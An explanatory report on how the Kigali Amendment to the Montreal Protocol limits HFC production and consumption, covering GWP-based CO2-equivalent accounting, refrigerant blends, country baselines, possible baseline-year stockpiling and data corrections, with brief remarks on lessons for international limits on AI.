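# How the Kigali Amendment limits HFCs, and which of its rules could serve limits on AI

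## What the Kigali Amendment controls and who is bound by it

The Kigali Amendment limits the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of synthetic gases that carry heat in refrigerators and air conditioners and warm the climate when they escape. Governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. It is the fifth amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries have given up nearly all of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each member country has its own ceiling, which falls in steps on dates set in the text, the last of them in 2047. Diplomats call the arrangement a phase-down and not a phase-out because countries will keep 15 or 20 per cent of a reference quantity.

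### The gases and where the demand for them came from

HFCs consist of hydrogen, fluorine and carbon. They contain no chlorine, the element through which older refrigerants destroy ozone, so they don't harm the ozone layer, but they do trap heat. HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars and household fridges, has a global warming potential (GWP) of 1,430, meaning that a tonne of it causes as much warming over 100 years as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The amendment lists 18 HFCs in a new Annex F to the Protocol, reproduced in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The weakest has a GWP of 53 and the strongest, HFC-23, has a GWP of 14,800. A listed gas counts towards a country's limit whether it is pure or part of a blend.

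HFCs are used mostly for cooling. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the Montreal Protocol, attributes 91 per cent of the world's HFC emissions in 2020 to refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Insulating foams contributed 5.5 per cent, aerosols and solvents 1.9 per cent and fire protection 1.6 per cent. These figures measure emissions rather than sales, so they probably understate uses such as foam, which releases its gas slowly.

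The Protocol created much of the demand for HFCs. Its members first gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that did the most damage to ozone, and developed countries had to stop by 1996. Many manufacturers moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but do far less harm. HCFC-22 scores 0.055 on the Protocol's scale of ozone damage, against 1.0 for CFC-12. The members then agreed to phase out HCFCs too. Under the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, developing countries had to freeze HCFCs in 2013 and cut them to 65 per cent of their reference level by 2020 and 32.5 per cent by 2025. They must stop in 2030, apart from a small allowance mainly for servicing old equipment. Factories that had to abandon HCFC-22 needed another refrigerant, and HFCs were available and permitted.

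Some HFCs warm the climate less than the chemicals they replaced. HFC-134a, for example, causes far less warming, tonne for tonne, than CFC-12, which has a GWP of 10,900. But HFC-125, an ingredient of common blends, has a GWP of 3,500, nearly double that of HCFC-22. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, because countries were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and people were buying more cooling appliances. According to a projection the Secretariat cites, emissions without the amendment would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

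That projection matters for the headline claim that full compliance with the treaty would avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho, of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, writing in The Indian Express (2026), cite a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C from the UN-backed scientific assessment of ozone depletion. Both figures compare a projection with the limits to one without them, so they depend on how fast HFC use would otherwise have grown. HFCs now make up only about 2 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to an estimate in an overview the Ozone Secretariat published in February 2026.

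Adding HFCs to an ozone treaty was odd because, unlike every earlier category of controlled chemical, they do not deplete the ozone layer. The Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed the change in 2009, and the negotiations took seven years. The legal justification was the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty, which obliges its parties to protect health and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. Article III of the amendment preserves any commitments countries already had on HFCs under the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol.

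### Production and consumption

The Kigali Amendment limits the production and consumption of HFCs, as the Protocol had always done for CFCs and HCFCs, whereas a climate treaty would normally limit emissions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* defines production as the amount a country makes, minus the amount it destroys by approved technologies and minus the amount it uses up entirely as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

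Suppose a country's factories make 100 tonnes of HFC-134a in a year. Chemical firms turn 10 tonnes into other products and the makers destroy 5, so the country's production counts as 85 tonnes. Traders import 30 tonnes and export 40. The country's consumption is 85 + 30 − 40 = 75 tonnes.

Those 75 tonnes count as consumed even if none of the gas has leaked or left a warehouse. If a dealer stores 20 tonnes for the following summer, they count toward this year's consumption and add nothing to next year's figure when technicians pump them into air conditioners. When a technician recovers refrigerant from a scrapped machine and a firm cleans and resells it in the same country, it does not count as production, so recycling gives a country more gas to use under the same limit.

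The definition of a controlled substance excludes gas already inside a manufactured product but includes gas in a storage or transport cylinder. If a manufacturer in the example fills air conditioners with 15 of the 75 tonnes and ships them abroad, the 15 tonnes still count toward the exporting country's consumption. The importing country's consumption does not change, even though the air conditioners will leak there.

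Countries that make HFCs face limits on both production and consumption. A country that exported everything it made would have zero consumption, so a consumption limit alone would restrain its factories only indirectly, through the limits on its customers, and a production limit alone would not bind a country with no HFC factory. The consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets one party transfer part of its HFC production allowance to another, as long as their combined total stays within the limits and both notify the Secretariat. It has no such general rule for HFC consumption, though member states of a regional bloc, in practice the European Union, may agree to meet their consumption limits jointly.

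The Amendment limits the production and consumption of HFCs rather than their emissions. According to the Secretariat, substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, though not all, which made the Protocol's model a better fit than the emissions rules of the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. Production and imports are also easier to measure than emissions. HFCs escape a little at a time from millions of machines, which officials cannot meter, but they enter an economy through far fewer chemical plants and customs posts.

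The negotiators made one exception, for HFC-23, the gas with the GWP of 14,800. It is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, so a limit on what a country deliberately produces and sells would miss much of it. Since 2020 the amendment has required countries to destroy, "to the extent practicable", the HFC-23 that their HCFC and HFC plants generate, and to report what each plant still emits.

Because the amendment limits production and consumption, it does not cover gas already inside equipment. Zaelke and Osho point out that refrigerant can leak during servicing or when an owner scraps an appliance, and that only recovery or destruction prevents those emissions. The Multilateral Fund has recently put $12 million into helping 127 developing countries inventory this gas and plan its disposal. The limits also leave out emissions from the electricity that cooling machines use. Many machines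 cause more emissions through the power they draw than through the refrigerant they lose, but the amendment does not require efficiency improvements.

### Who has to comply

Under the Montreal Protocol, an amendment changes the treaty's text, for instance by adding new substances, and binds only the parties that ratify it. An adjustment changes limits that are already in the treaty and binds all parties without further ratification. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists in 2016, so governments could add them only by amendment.

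The delegates' agreement in Kigali therefore did not yet bind any country. A government ratifies the amendment by depositing a formal document with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who keeps the official record. The amendment needed 20 ratifications to enter into force. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), a notice to member governments, records that it reached that number on 17 November 2017, more than a year before the start date. For a country that ratifies later, the obligations begin on the ninetieth day after it deposits its document.

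The amendment binds states, not companies. Each government must write domestic laws that keep its importers and manufacturers under the national ceiling, and it may go further than the treaty requires. *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017), an Ozone Secretariat briefing note for governments, advises having those laws ready before ratifying because, under international law, inadequate domestic law does not excuse a breach.

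In November 2026 the news site allAfrica, citing the Ozone Secretariat, reported that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties, or 88.9 per cent, had joined the amendment. This fits the earlier figures. The Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), a decision of the yearly Meeting of the Parties, gives an official count of 169 on 7 November 2025. The Secretariat's draft note of July 2026 gives 173, and Zaelke and Osho counted 175 by early October. The other 22 parties must still follow the Protocol's rules on CFCs and HCFCs, but they have no HFC limits.

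The main division among countries that have joined is between Article 5 and non-Article 5 parties. Article 5 of the Protocol gives developing countries later deadlines. A developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (fire-extinguishing gases) per head when it joined, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. HFC use does not affect whether a country qualifies. Non-Article 5 parties, which are mostly industrialised countries, have had HFC limits since 2019. India, an Article 5 party in the later of two groups, will face its first limit in 2028.

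Non-Article 5 parties contribute to a Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs that Article 5 parties incur in complying. Under the Protocol, an Article 5 party may notify the Secretariat if it has taken all practicable steps but still cannot meet its limits because it has not received the finance or technology it needs. The other parties may not then open non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do.

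### The parts of the control system

People planning international limits on AI look at this treaty for two reasons. Its members ration a valuable commercial product country by country, on dates that industry knows decades ahead. Governments also began modestly, with a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs, and tightened the rules as substitutes appeared. Mostafa Tolba, the former UN environment chief, called this approach "start and strengthen", as quoted by Zaelke and Osho. Whether the same steps could work for computing power or AI capabilities depends on how each step works for HFCs.

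There are six of them:

1. The parties needed a common unit, the CO2 equivalent, so that they could add up 18 gases of very different strength in one figure.
2. Each country has a baseline, a reference quantity that a formula derives from its past HFC and HCFC figures, so that a percentage cut means a definite amount for that country.
3. Groups and timetables set the percentage of its baseline that each country may produce and consume in a given year, with later dates for those that need longer.
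4. Governments license imports and exports of HFCs and report their figures every year, which gives the Secretariat the means to compare each country with its ceiling.
5. An exemption for high ambient temperatures lets listed hot countries exceed their limits for three types of air conditioner, since some substitutes work less well in extreme heat.
6. From 2033, parties must ban trade in HFCs with states that have not joined, which gives outsiders a reason to ratify and makes it harder for producers to escape the limits by moving to a country without them.

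## Converting HFCs into CO2 equivalents

The Montreal Protocol had a method for adding up gases of different strength long before Kigali. Under Article 3, a government multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential, then adds up the results for each group of chemicals. A chemical's ozone-depleting potential is the ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The annexes to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) give CFC-12 a value of 1.0 and CFC-115 a value of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-115 count together as 130.

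This method fails for HFCs because their ozone-depleting potential is zero. A country could import a million tonnes of HFC-134a and its calculated level would still be zero. If negotiators had limited plain tonnes instead, a tonne of HFC-23 would have counted the same as a tonne of HFC-152, although HFC-23 causes about 280 times as much warming.

### The conversion rule

The Kigali Amendment therefore added a second paragraph to Article 3. For the HFC limits, each country multiplies its tonnes by the GWPs printed in the treaty's annexes and adds up all the HFCs in one total:

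CO2 equivalents = (tonnes of gas A × GWP of A) + (tonnes of gas B × GWP of B) + …

The UN Environment Programme's current text of *Article 3* contains both the ozone rule and the warming rule, because the ozone rule still governs the older chemicals. HCFC-22 is therefore weighted at 0.055 towards a country's HCFC limit and at 1,810 when the country calculates how much its past HCFC use adds to its HFC baseline.

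The treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office gives HFC-32 a GWP of 675 and HFC-143a a GWP of 4,470. HFC-134a has a GWP of 1,430, so a country that consumes 75 tonnes of it in a year reports 75 × 1,430 = 107,250 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

### Refrigerant blends

Many refrigerants are mixtures, and the annexes have no entries for mixtures. UNEP's *Refrigerant Blends*, a fact sheet for officials, explains that the GWP of a blend is the average of its ingredients' GWPs, weighted by mass. R-410A, which manufacturers have used widely in air conditioners, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125:

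(0.50 × 675) + (0.50 × 3,500) = 337.5 + 1,750 = 2,087.5, or about 2,088

R-404A, common in commercial refrigeration and refrigerated lorries, contains 44 per cent HFC-125, 52 per cent HFC-143a and 4 per cent HFC-134a:

(0.44 × 3,500) + (0.52 × 4,470) + (0.04 × 1,430) = 1,540 + 2,324.4 + 57.2 = 3,921.6, or about 3,922

The gap between R-410A and HFC-32 matters most in practice, because makers of air conditioners can replace the blend with pure HFC-32 in new models. If a country had a limit of 1 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent and used it only for air conditioning, it could supply 479 tonnes of R-410A or 1,481 tonnes of HFC-32, about three times as much.

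If the limit then falls by 40 per cent, the country can still supply 889 tonnes of HFC-32, more than the 479 tonnes of R-410A it started with. Its supply drops to 479 tonnes only when the limit has fallen by 68 per cent. At 15 per cent of the original limit, the final level for developed countries, it can supply 222 tonnes. Switching to HFC-32 can therefore meet the early cuts even while demand for cooling grows, but to meet the last ones the country must also use less refrigerant or move to one with an even lower warming potential.

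### One total for all the gases

UNEP calls this a "basket approach". No HFC has a limit of its own, so a government can begin wherever substitutes are cheapest and leave the difficult uses until later. In many markets, makers of household fridges have already moved to isobutane, a hydrocarbon the amendment does not control. The Ozone Secretariat describes transport refrigeration as one of the hardest parts of the cold chain to convert, because the equipment has to withstand vibration and a wide range of temperatures. A country can keep supplying R-404A for refrigerated lorries and make its cuts in air conditioning.

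The Protocol had always added gases together within a group, but ozone weights in the main CFC group run only from 0.6 to 1.0, so a country gained little by swapping one CFC for another and had to give them up altogether. The GWPs of the listed HFCs, leaving aside HFC-23, run from 53 to 9,810, so under Kigali a country can make most of its cuts for years by switching to HFCs with lower GWPs.

This freedom means that a country's total can fall while its use of a particular gas rises. A country that consumes 100 tonnes of R-404A and 200 tonnes of HFC-32 has a total of about 527,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If it later consumes 40 tonnes of R-404A and 450 tonnes of HFC-32, its total falls by 13 per cent, to about 461,000 tonnes, even though its use of HFC-32 has more than doubled.

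Something like this seems to be happening. The Ozone Secretariat reports that worldwide HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that HFC-32 has gained significant market share, particularly in China and India. This is progress under the treaty's measure, and it also benefits the climate wherever HFC-32 replaces R-410A. But each new HFC-32 machine may need topping up with refrigerant for many years, while the limits become much lower.

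### Values from 2007

The printed GWPs come from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Its 2021 report revised most of them and is the source of the table's IPCC columns and lifetimes. The figures for the two blends are calculated from their ingredients.

| Refrigerant | Average lifetime in the air (years) | GWP in the treaty | IPCC 2021, over 100 years | IPCC 2021, over 20 years |
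|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 5.4 | 675 | 771 | 2,690 |
| HFC-134a | 14 | 1,430 | 1,530 | 4,140 |
| HFC-125 | 30 | 3,500 | 3,740 | 6,740 |
| HFC-143a | 51 | 4,470 | 5,810 | 7,840 |
| HFC-23 | 228 | 14,800 | 14,600 | 12,400 |
| R-410A | – | 2,088 | 2,256 | 4,715 |
| R-404A | – | 3,922 | 4,728 | 7,208 |

The treaty's 100-year value for HFC-143a is the most understated. The 2021 value is 30 per cent higher, which raises the value for the blend R-404A by about a fifth. The 2021 values are also 14 per cent higher for HFC-32 and 7 per cent higher for HFC-134a and HFC-125, but slightly lower for HFC-23.

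One reason to keep the old numbers is that the new ones will change too. UNEP's *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants* lists the IPCC's values for HFC-134a as 1,300 in 1995, 1,430 in 2007 and 1,300 again in 2014. The IPCC's 2021 report gives 1,530, and a newer list from the International Institute of Refrigeration, *Global warming potential (GWP) of HFC refrigerants*, gives 1,470. Each estimate is also highly uncertain. UNEP cites a 2011 ozone assessment that put HCFC-22 at 1,790, plus or minus 630. A government that rewrote its import quotas after every report would often have been reacting to noise in the estimates.

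EFCTC, a trade association of European fluorocarbon producers, argues that updating the GWPs would achieve very little. Each limit is a percentage of a baseline that is also in CO2 equivalents, so new GWPs would change the limit along with the consumption measured against it. In *Learn About Selecting and Using GWP values for Refrigerants* (2021), EFCTC recalculated the EU's HFC supply with three sets of GWPs and found a similar effect in every year, including the baseline years.

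Its members sell these gases and have an interest in stable rules, but the arithmetic largely supports the association's position. Suppose a country's baseline consisted entirely of R-404A and it now uses only HFC-32. With the treaty's values, each tonne in the baseline entitles it to 5.8 tonnes of HFC-32 before any percentage cut. With the 2021 values it would get 6.1 tonnes, so the update would loosen its limit slightly. If the baseline were R-410A instead, the update would tighten the limit, from 3.1 tonnes to 2.9. Both changes are between 5 and 6 per cent, which is small next to cuts of 80 or 85 per cent. Designers of AI limits would also have to choose between a stable unit and a current one, but they would not know that the error would be so small.

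The European Union has also kept the old numbers. Its 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases uses the same GWPs for the main HFCs as the IPCC's 2007 report, according to a table by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026). The Protocol's ozone weights have changed at least once, although EFCTC claims they have not changed since 1987. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cut the value for methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6. Governments can also revise the GWPs listed in the Protocol by adjustment.

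### A hundred years or twenty

The choice of period matters far more than the choice of report. To calculate a GWP, scientists add up the extra energy that a kilogram of the gas traps over a chosen number of years and divide it by the energy that a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same time:

GWP over H years = energy trapped by 1 kg of the gas in H years ÷ energy trapped by 1 kg of CO2 in H years

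The IPCC's figure for the heat trapped by a kilogram of HFC-134a is 101 over 20 years and only 137 over 100, because most of the gas breaks down in the first 20 years. Carbon dioxide lasts longer, so its figure rises from 0.0243 to 0.0895. Dividing the HFC-134a figures by those for carbon dioxide gives a GWP of roughly 4,140 over 20 years and 1,530 over 100. HFC-23 has a higher GWP over 100 years than over 20, because it outlasts much of the carbon dioxide.

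Campaigners tend to prefer the 20-year period. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* puts the most abundant HFC at 3,790 times the strength of carbon dioxide over 20 years. Since the average HFC lasts about 15 years in the air, a 20-year figure reflects how a cut would affect the climate over the next few decades. But using 20-year figures would also narrow the differences between gases. By the IPCC's figures, HFC-143a is 7.5 times as strong as HFC-32 over 100 years but 2.9 times as strong over 20. Companies would have less reason to abandon HFC-143a, which goes on warming the planet for decades after HFC-32 has gone.

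With 20-year values, a country could replace a tonne of R-410A with only 1.75 tonnes of HFC-32, where the treaty allows 3.1. A country that used the full 3.1 tonnes would report no change in CO2 equivalents, but if all the gas escaped, it would cause about 76 per cent more warming over the following 20 years than the R-410A would have. EFCTC's point about baselines does not remove this problem, because 20-year values would change the baseline and the new gas by very different proportions. For example, a tonne of R-404A in the baseline would allow 2.7 tonnes of HFC-32, down from 5.8.

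The 100-year period is a convention, and measurements can't show whether it is the right one. It suits a treaty whose last cut comes in 2047, and it gives long-lived gases more of the weight they deserve than a shorter period would. But it makes a large shift to HFC-32 look better for the climate in the reported totals than it will be over the next two decades.

### Gases with no value

Annex C to the Protocol has 40 entries for HCFCs, but only eight have a GWP. A footnote sets the rest at zero until the parties add a value, although some of these gases do warm the climate. For example, the IPCC gives a GWP of 388 to HCFC-133a, one form of an HCFC with no GWP in the annex. HCFCs affect the HFC limits only through the baselines, so a zero makes a country's baseline smaller and its limits tighter. The effect is probably tiny, because the eight gases with values are the ones the annex marks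 as the most commercially viable.

The Kigali Amendment limits only the HFCs listed in Annex F. The IPCC's table includes several that the annex omits, among them HFC-245cb, with a GWP of 4,550, and HFC-227ca, with a GWP of 2,980. Neither is among the common refrigerants in UNEP's fact sheet on blends, so the omission seems to have no practical effect for now. If a company found a use for one of them, governments would need a new amendment to limit it.

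The commercially important omission is hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), and it is deliberate. EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment* notes that the amendment does not include this newer family, which chemists class as unsaturated HFCs. Their molecules contain a double bond between carbon atoms, which makes them break down quickly. HFO-1234yf, now used in car air conditioning, lasts about 12 days in the air, and the IPCC gives it a 100-year GWP of about 0.5.

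Leaving HFOs out barely affects the totals. For example, R-513A is 56 per cent HFO-1234yf and 44 per cent HFC-134a. UNEP gives it a GWP of 631, and the HFC-134a accounts for 629 of that. But the exclusion gives manufacturers an incentive to dilute HFCs with HFOs, since the blend uses up less of the limit than undiluted HFCs would.

### New gas and old gas

The limits count potential warming when HFCs are supplied, so they leave out the gas already in equipment. The Ozone Secretariat cites a study estimating that machines, foams and other stores held 7.68 million tonnes of ozone-depleting gases and HFCs in 2022, equivalent to 13.4 billion tonnes of CO2 if it all escaped. That is about nine times the world's HFC emissions in 2020, although the stock also includes CFCs and HCFCs. The same study projects that the HFC part will keep growing until around 2030, because people are still buying cooling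 equipment faster than they scrap it.

Emissions can therefore keep rising after supply begins to fall. The World Meteorological Organization's ozone assessment, WMO (2022), found that every major HFC had become more abundant in the air since 2016 and that the warming effect of HFCs had grown by around a third by 2020. Developing countries had no limits yet, so these increases don't show whether the amendment works, but they do show how far the atmosphere can lag behind a treaty that acts on sales.

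The limits give firms some indirect incentive to recover gas from the old stock. Recovered gas does not count towards the limits, so it gains value as new gas becomes scarce. According to the Ozone Secretariat, EU firms reclaimed 2,086 tonnes of HFCs in 2024, about the same weight as the new HFCs made in EU factories. That was only around 5 per cent of the EU's HFC supply.

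## Calculating each country's baseline

Every country works out its baseline from a formula with two parts. One part is the country's average yearly HFC consumption over three set years. The other is a share of its HCFC baseline, the older reference quantity that the Protocol uses for HCFC limits. Countries convert both into CO2 equivalents and add them together:

Baseline = average yearly HFC consumption in three set years + (set share × HCFC baseline)

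### Four versions of the formula

The years and the share depend on the type of country. Both come from the treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The table applies them to an imaginary country whose HFC consumption averaged 10 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent over the three years and whose HCFC baseline is 5 million tonnes.

| Countries | HFC years | Share of HCFC baseline | Baseline in the example (million tonnes) |
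|---|---|---|---|
| Most non-Article 5 parties | 2011–2013 | 15% | 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 10 + 1.25 = 11.25 |
| Article 5, Group 1 | 2020–2022 | 65% | 10 + 3.25 = 13.25 |
| Article 5, Group 2 | 2024–2026 | 65% | 10 + 3.25 = 13.25 |

The example keeps HFC use the same in every row, so it leaves out the effect of the baseline years, which can be much larger than the effect of the HCFC share. If a country's HFC use grew by 10 per cent a year, its average for 2020–2022 would be 2.4 times its 2011–2013 average, and its average for 2024–2026 would be 3.5 times its 2011–2013 average.

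Article 2F of the Protocol sets the HCFC baseline of a non-Article 5 party as its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 2.8 per cent of its CFC consumption in the same year. Negotiators included some CFCs because they expected HCFCs to replace part of them. Suppose a country consumed 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1989. The HCFC-22 comes to 3.62 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent (2,000 × 1,810) and the CFC-12 to 3.05 million (0.028 × 10,000 × 10,900). The HCFC baseline is therefore 6.67 million tonnes, and 15 per cent of that, 1 million tonnes, is added to the country's HFC baseline. The Kigali Amendment does not limit CFCs, but it lists GWPs for five of them because countries need those values for this calculation.

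Article 5 parties have a simpler rule. Under paragraph 8 ter of Article 5, their HCFC baseline is the average of their HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010.

A country that makes HFCs also has a production baseline, which it calculates from its HFC and HCFC production over the same years. The United States has a consumption baseline of about 300 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent and a production baseline of about 380 million. China's are about 900 million and 1.85 billion, because Chinese factories supply much of the rest of the world. Using China's consumption baseline for both limits would have forced it to halve its output at once, while using its production baseline for both would have let it double the amount it used at home.

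Most countries make no HFCs, so they have only a consumption baseline, which is often tiny. Samoa's is 20,557 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). That would cover about 14 tonnes of HFC-134a a year.

### Why past HCFC use counts

Without the HCFC share, countries that were slow to adopt HFCs would have smaller baselines than those that had already switched. A country that still cooled its buildings with HCFC-22 in the baseline years would have to give it up with little room to import HFCs as a replacement.

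The shares are close to what the HCFC rules allowed in the baseline years. Article 5 parties could consume up to 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline from 2020 to 2024, and non-Article 5 parties up to 25 per cent of theirs from 2010 to 2014. A Group 1 country that used its whole HCFC allowance in 2020–2022 therefore has an HFC baseline equal to its combined consumption of HFCs and HCFCs. In the example, the baseline is 10 million tonnes of HFCs plus 3.25 million of HCFCs.

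Many countries used fewer HCFCs than they were allowed, so their baselines are higher than their past use. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) puts the latest HCFC consumption of developing countries at 35.9 per cent of their combined baseline. If the country in the example had already been at that level in 2020–2022, it would have consumed 11.8 million tonnes of HFCs and HCFCs together. With a baseline of 13.25 million, it could increase its consumption by 12 per cent before the first limit had any effect.

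The country could gain further room by switching to a gas with a lower warming potential. The HCFC share adds 3.25 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to its baseline, which equals about 1,800 tonnes of HCFC-22 or 4,800 tonnes of HFC-32. Replacing HCFC-22 with HFC-32 would therefore let it fill more than twice as many machines.

The HFC baseline of a Group 2 country also includes 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline, although its baseline years are later (2024–2026). This is generous because the HCFC limit halved in 2025, so the country could consume on average at most 43 per cent of its HCFC baseline a year over those three years. Where HFCs have already replaced HCFCs, the HFCs also raise the country's HFC average, so the formula can count the same demand for cooling twice.

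HCFCs may account for nearly all of a country's baseline or almost none of it, as the records of two West African importers show. Mali's figure in the HCFC column is its official baseline minus its HFC average.

| Country | Average HFC use, 2020–2022 (tonnes CO2e) | 65% of HCFC baseline | HFC baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea, after corrections | 1,779,953 | 19,000 | 1,798,954 |
| Mali, as first reported | 79,633 | 320,302 | 399,935 |

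Four-fifths of Mali's baseline comes from HCFCs it consumed in 2009 and 2010. An error in those figures would affect the country's HFC limits for as long as the treaty lasts.

### Whether extra use in the baseline years paid off

When governments adopted the amendment in October 2016, the baseline years for developed countries were already over, so it was too late to change HFC use in those years. The baseline years for developing countries were still four to ten years away, which gave governments time to start collecting data and poorer countries time to catch up. UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) records that several delegations at the Kigali meeting asked for national figures on HFC production and consumption, and an expert replied that none were available. Even the totals for developed and developing countries were uncertain.

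But a country could also see that consuming more in those years would raise its later limits. An extra tonne of CO2 equivalent in one baseline year adds a third of a tonne to the three-year average and therefore to the baseline. A Group 1 country may consume its whole baseline every year from 2024 to 2028, and a falling percentage of it after that. The extra tonne therefore lets the country consume a total of 5.5 tonnes more from 2024 to the end of 2044. For a Group 2 country, the gain is 5.3 tonnes by the end of 2046.

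Companies, not governments, buy refrigerant. A company that buys more than it needs pays for the extra gas itself, while the whole country shares the higher baseline. Companies have a stronger motive to raise the baseline if they expect their government to divide the national limit according to past sales. Each company then has a reason to sell as much as it can in the baseline years, even at a loss.

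HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties peaked in 2022, the last Group 1 baseline year, and began to fall in 2023. The Ozone Secretariat calls the fall "a significant achievement" because it came before any obligation. The timing is also consistent with countries having increased purchases to raise their baselines. In 2023, Group 1 consumption no longer raised the baseline, and no limit applied until 2024. If buyers had only been stocking up before the freeze, purchases should have risen in 2023 rather than fallen.

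A change in the mix of gases could also have lowered the total, since a tonne of HFC-32 counts for less than a tonne of R-410A. It probably does not explain the whole fall, because trade also fell by weight. According to the Ozone Secretariat, reported exports of all chemicals under the Protocol rose by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2022, to 730,000 tonnes, and then fell by 12 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The number of countries reporting exports rose from 41 to 52 over the same two years, so missing reports are unlikely to explain the drop. These totals include HCFCs and sales to developed countries, which had their own limits, so they are only indirect evidence about HFCs in Article 5 parties.

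The pandemic may also explain the peak. Lockdowns and closed hotels would have held down demand in 2020 and 2021, and customers may have made up for delayed purchases in 2022. National figures are mixed. Between 2020 and 2022, HFC consumption grew by 85 per cent in Nigeria, according to its corrected data, and by 72 per cent in Belize, but fell by 10 per cent in Guinea and 17 per cent in Morocco. These four countries have little effect on the overall total because, as delegates in Kigali pointed out, a very small number of countries account for much of the world's HFC production and consumption. China alone could have caused the peak.

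In some countries the pandemic lowered the baseline. Saint Lucia's baseline is 83,735 tonnes, and it consumed 104,747 tonnes in 2024, a quarter more. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes a 2023 decision by the Meeting of the Parties on the pandemic's effects on certain countries' HFC baselines. Under that decision, the Protocol's compliance committee has postponed its review of Saint Lucia. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025), a campaign group, the deferral lasts until the 2026 data. Of the 122 countries with the relevant data, the group counted 14 that had reported consumption above their baselines.

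Stockpiling by large producers and their customers could plausibly explain the 2022 peak, but the totals can't separate it from a rebound after the pandemic, and both may well have happened. In November 2025 the Multilateral Fund's chief officer, Tina Birmpili, told the compliance committee that figures for 2023 and 2024 might not reflect countries' current HFC consumption, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). Buyers using up old stock would produce that result, though the report doesn't record her giving a reason. The Fund's governing committee plans to discuss how to credit HFC reductions in countries whose consumption fluctuated widely during the baseline years.

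The Group 2 countries, which include India and Saudi Arabia, are now where Group 1 was four years ago, with two of their three baseline years finished. The Ozone Secretariat will set their baselines from 2027. In November 2025, five Group 2 countries that had recently ratified still had not reported their 2024 figures, and in July 2026 Saudi Arabia still had not reported all its baseline data. Rising consumption in 2024 and 2025 would not by itself point to a build-up, because these are hot countries where people are buying their first air conditioners. Consumption in 2027 will be a better test, because extra purchases will no longer raise the baseline and the freeze will still be a year away. A sharp fall that year, without a recession or a pandemic to explain it, would strongly suggest that there had been a build-up.

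### Correcting the figures afterwards

Many developing countries had no working system for licensing HFC imports in 2020–2022, so some reported figures that were badly wrong. The Protocol lets them apply for a correction. A country must identify the year of the mistake, explain it and show why the new figure is right, with documents such as import licences, invoices, customs papers or surveys. The compliance committee examines the request and the Meeting of the Parties decides.

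In November 2025 the parties approved requests from 11 countries. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) sets them out year by year. The committee dealt with more requests in July 2026. The table shows how some of these requests affect the HFC part of the formula.

| Country | Average HFC use 2020–2022, first report (tonnes CO2e) | Corrected or requested | Status |
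|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 9,458,678 | 19,257,305 | Approved 2025 |
| Morocco | 1,250,957 | 2,140,202 | Approved 2025 |
| Guinea | 1,343,328 | 1,779,953 | Approved 2025 |
| Belize | 444,384 | 105,271 | Committee recommended approval in 2026 |
| Armenia | 326,203 | 592,421 | Awaiting evidence |
| Mali | 79,633 | 1,173,597 | Awaiting evidence |

Guinea also corrected its HCFC figures for 2009 and 2010, which had been about 25 times too high. The two corrections nearly cancelled out, so its baseline fell by only 1.5 per cent. Morocco's new baseline brought it into compliance for 2024. Belize had used the wrong factors to convert units, and its figure for 2021 was about ten times too high. It asked for a correction that would cut its baseline by 67 per cent.

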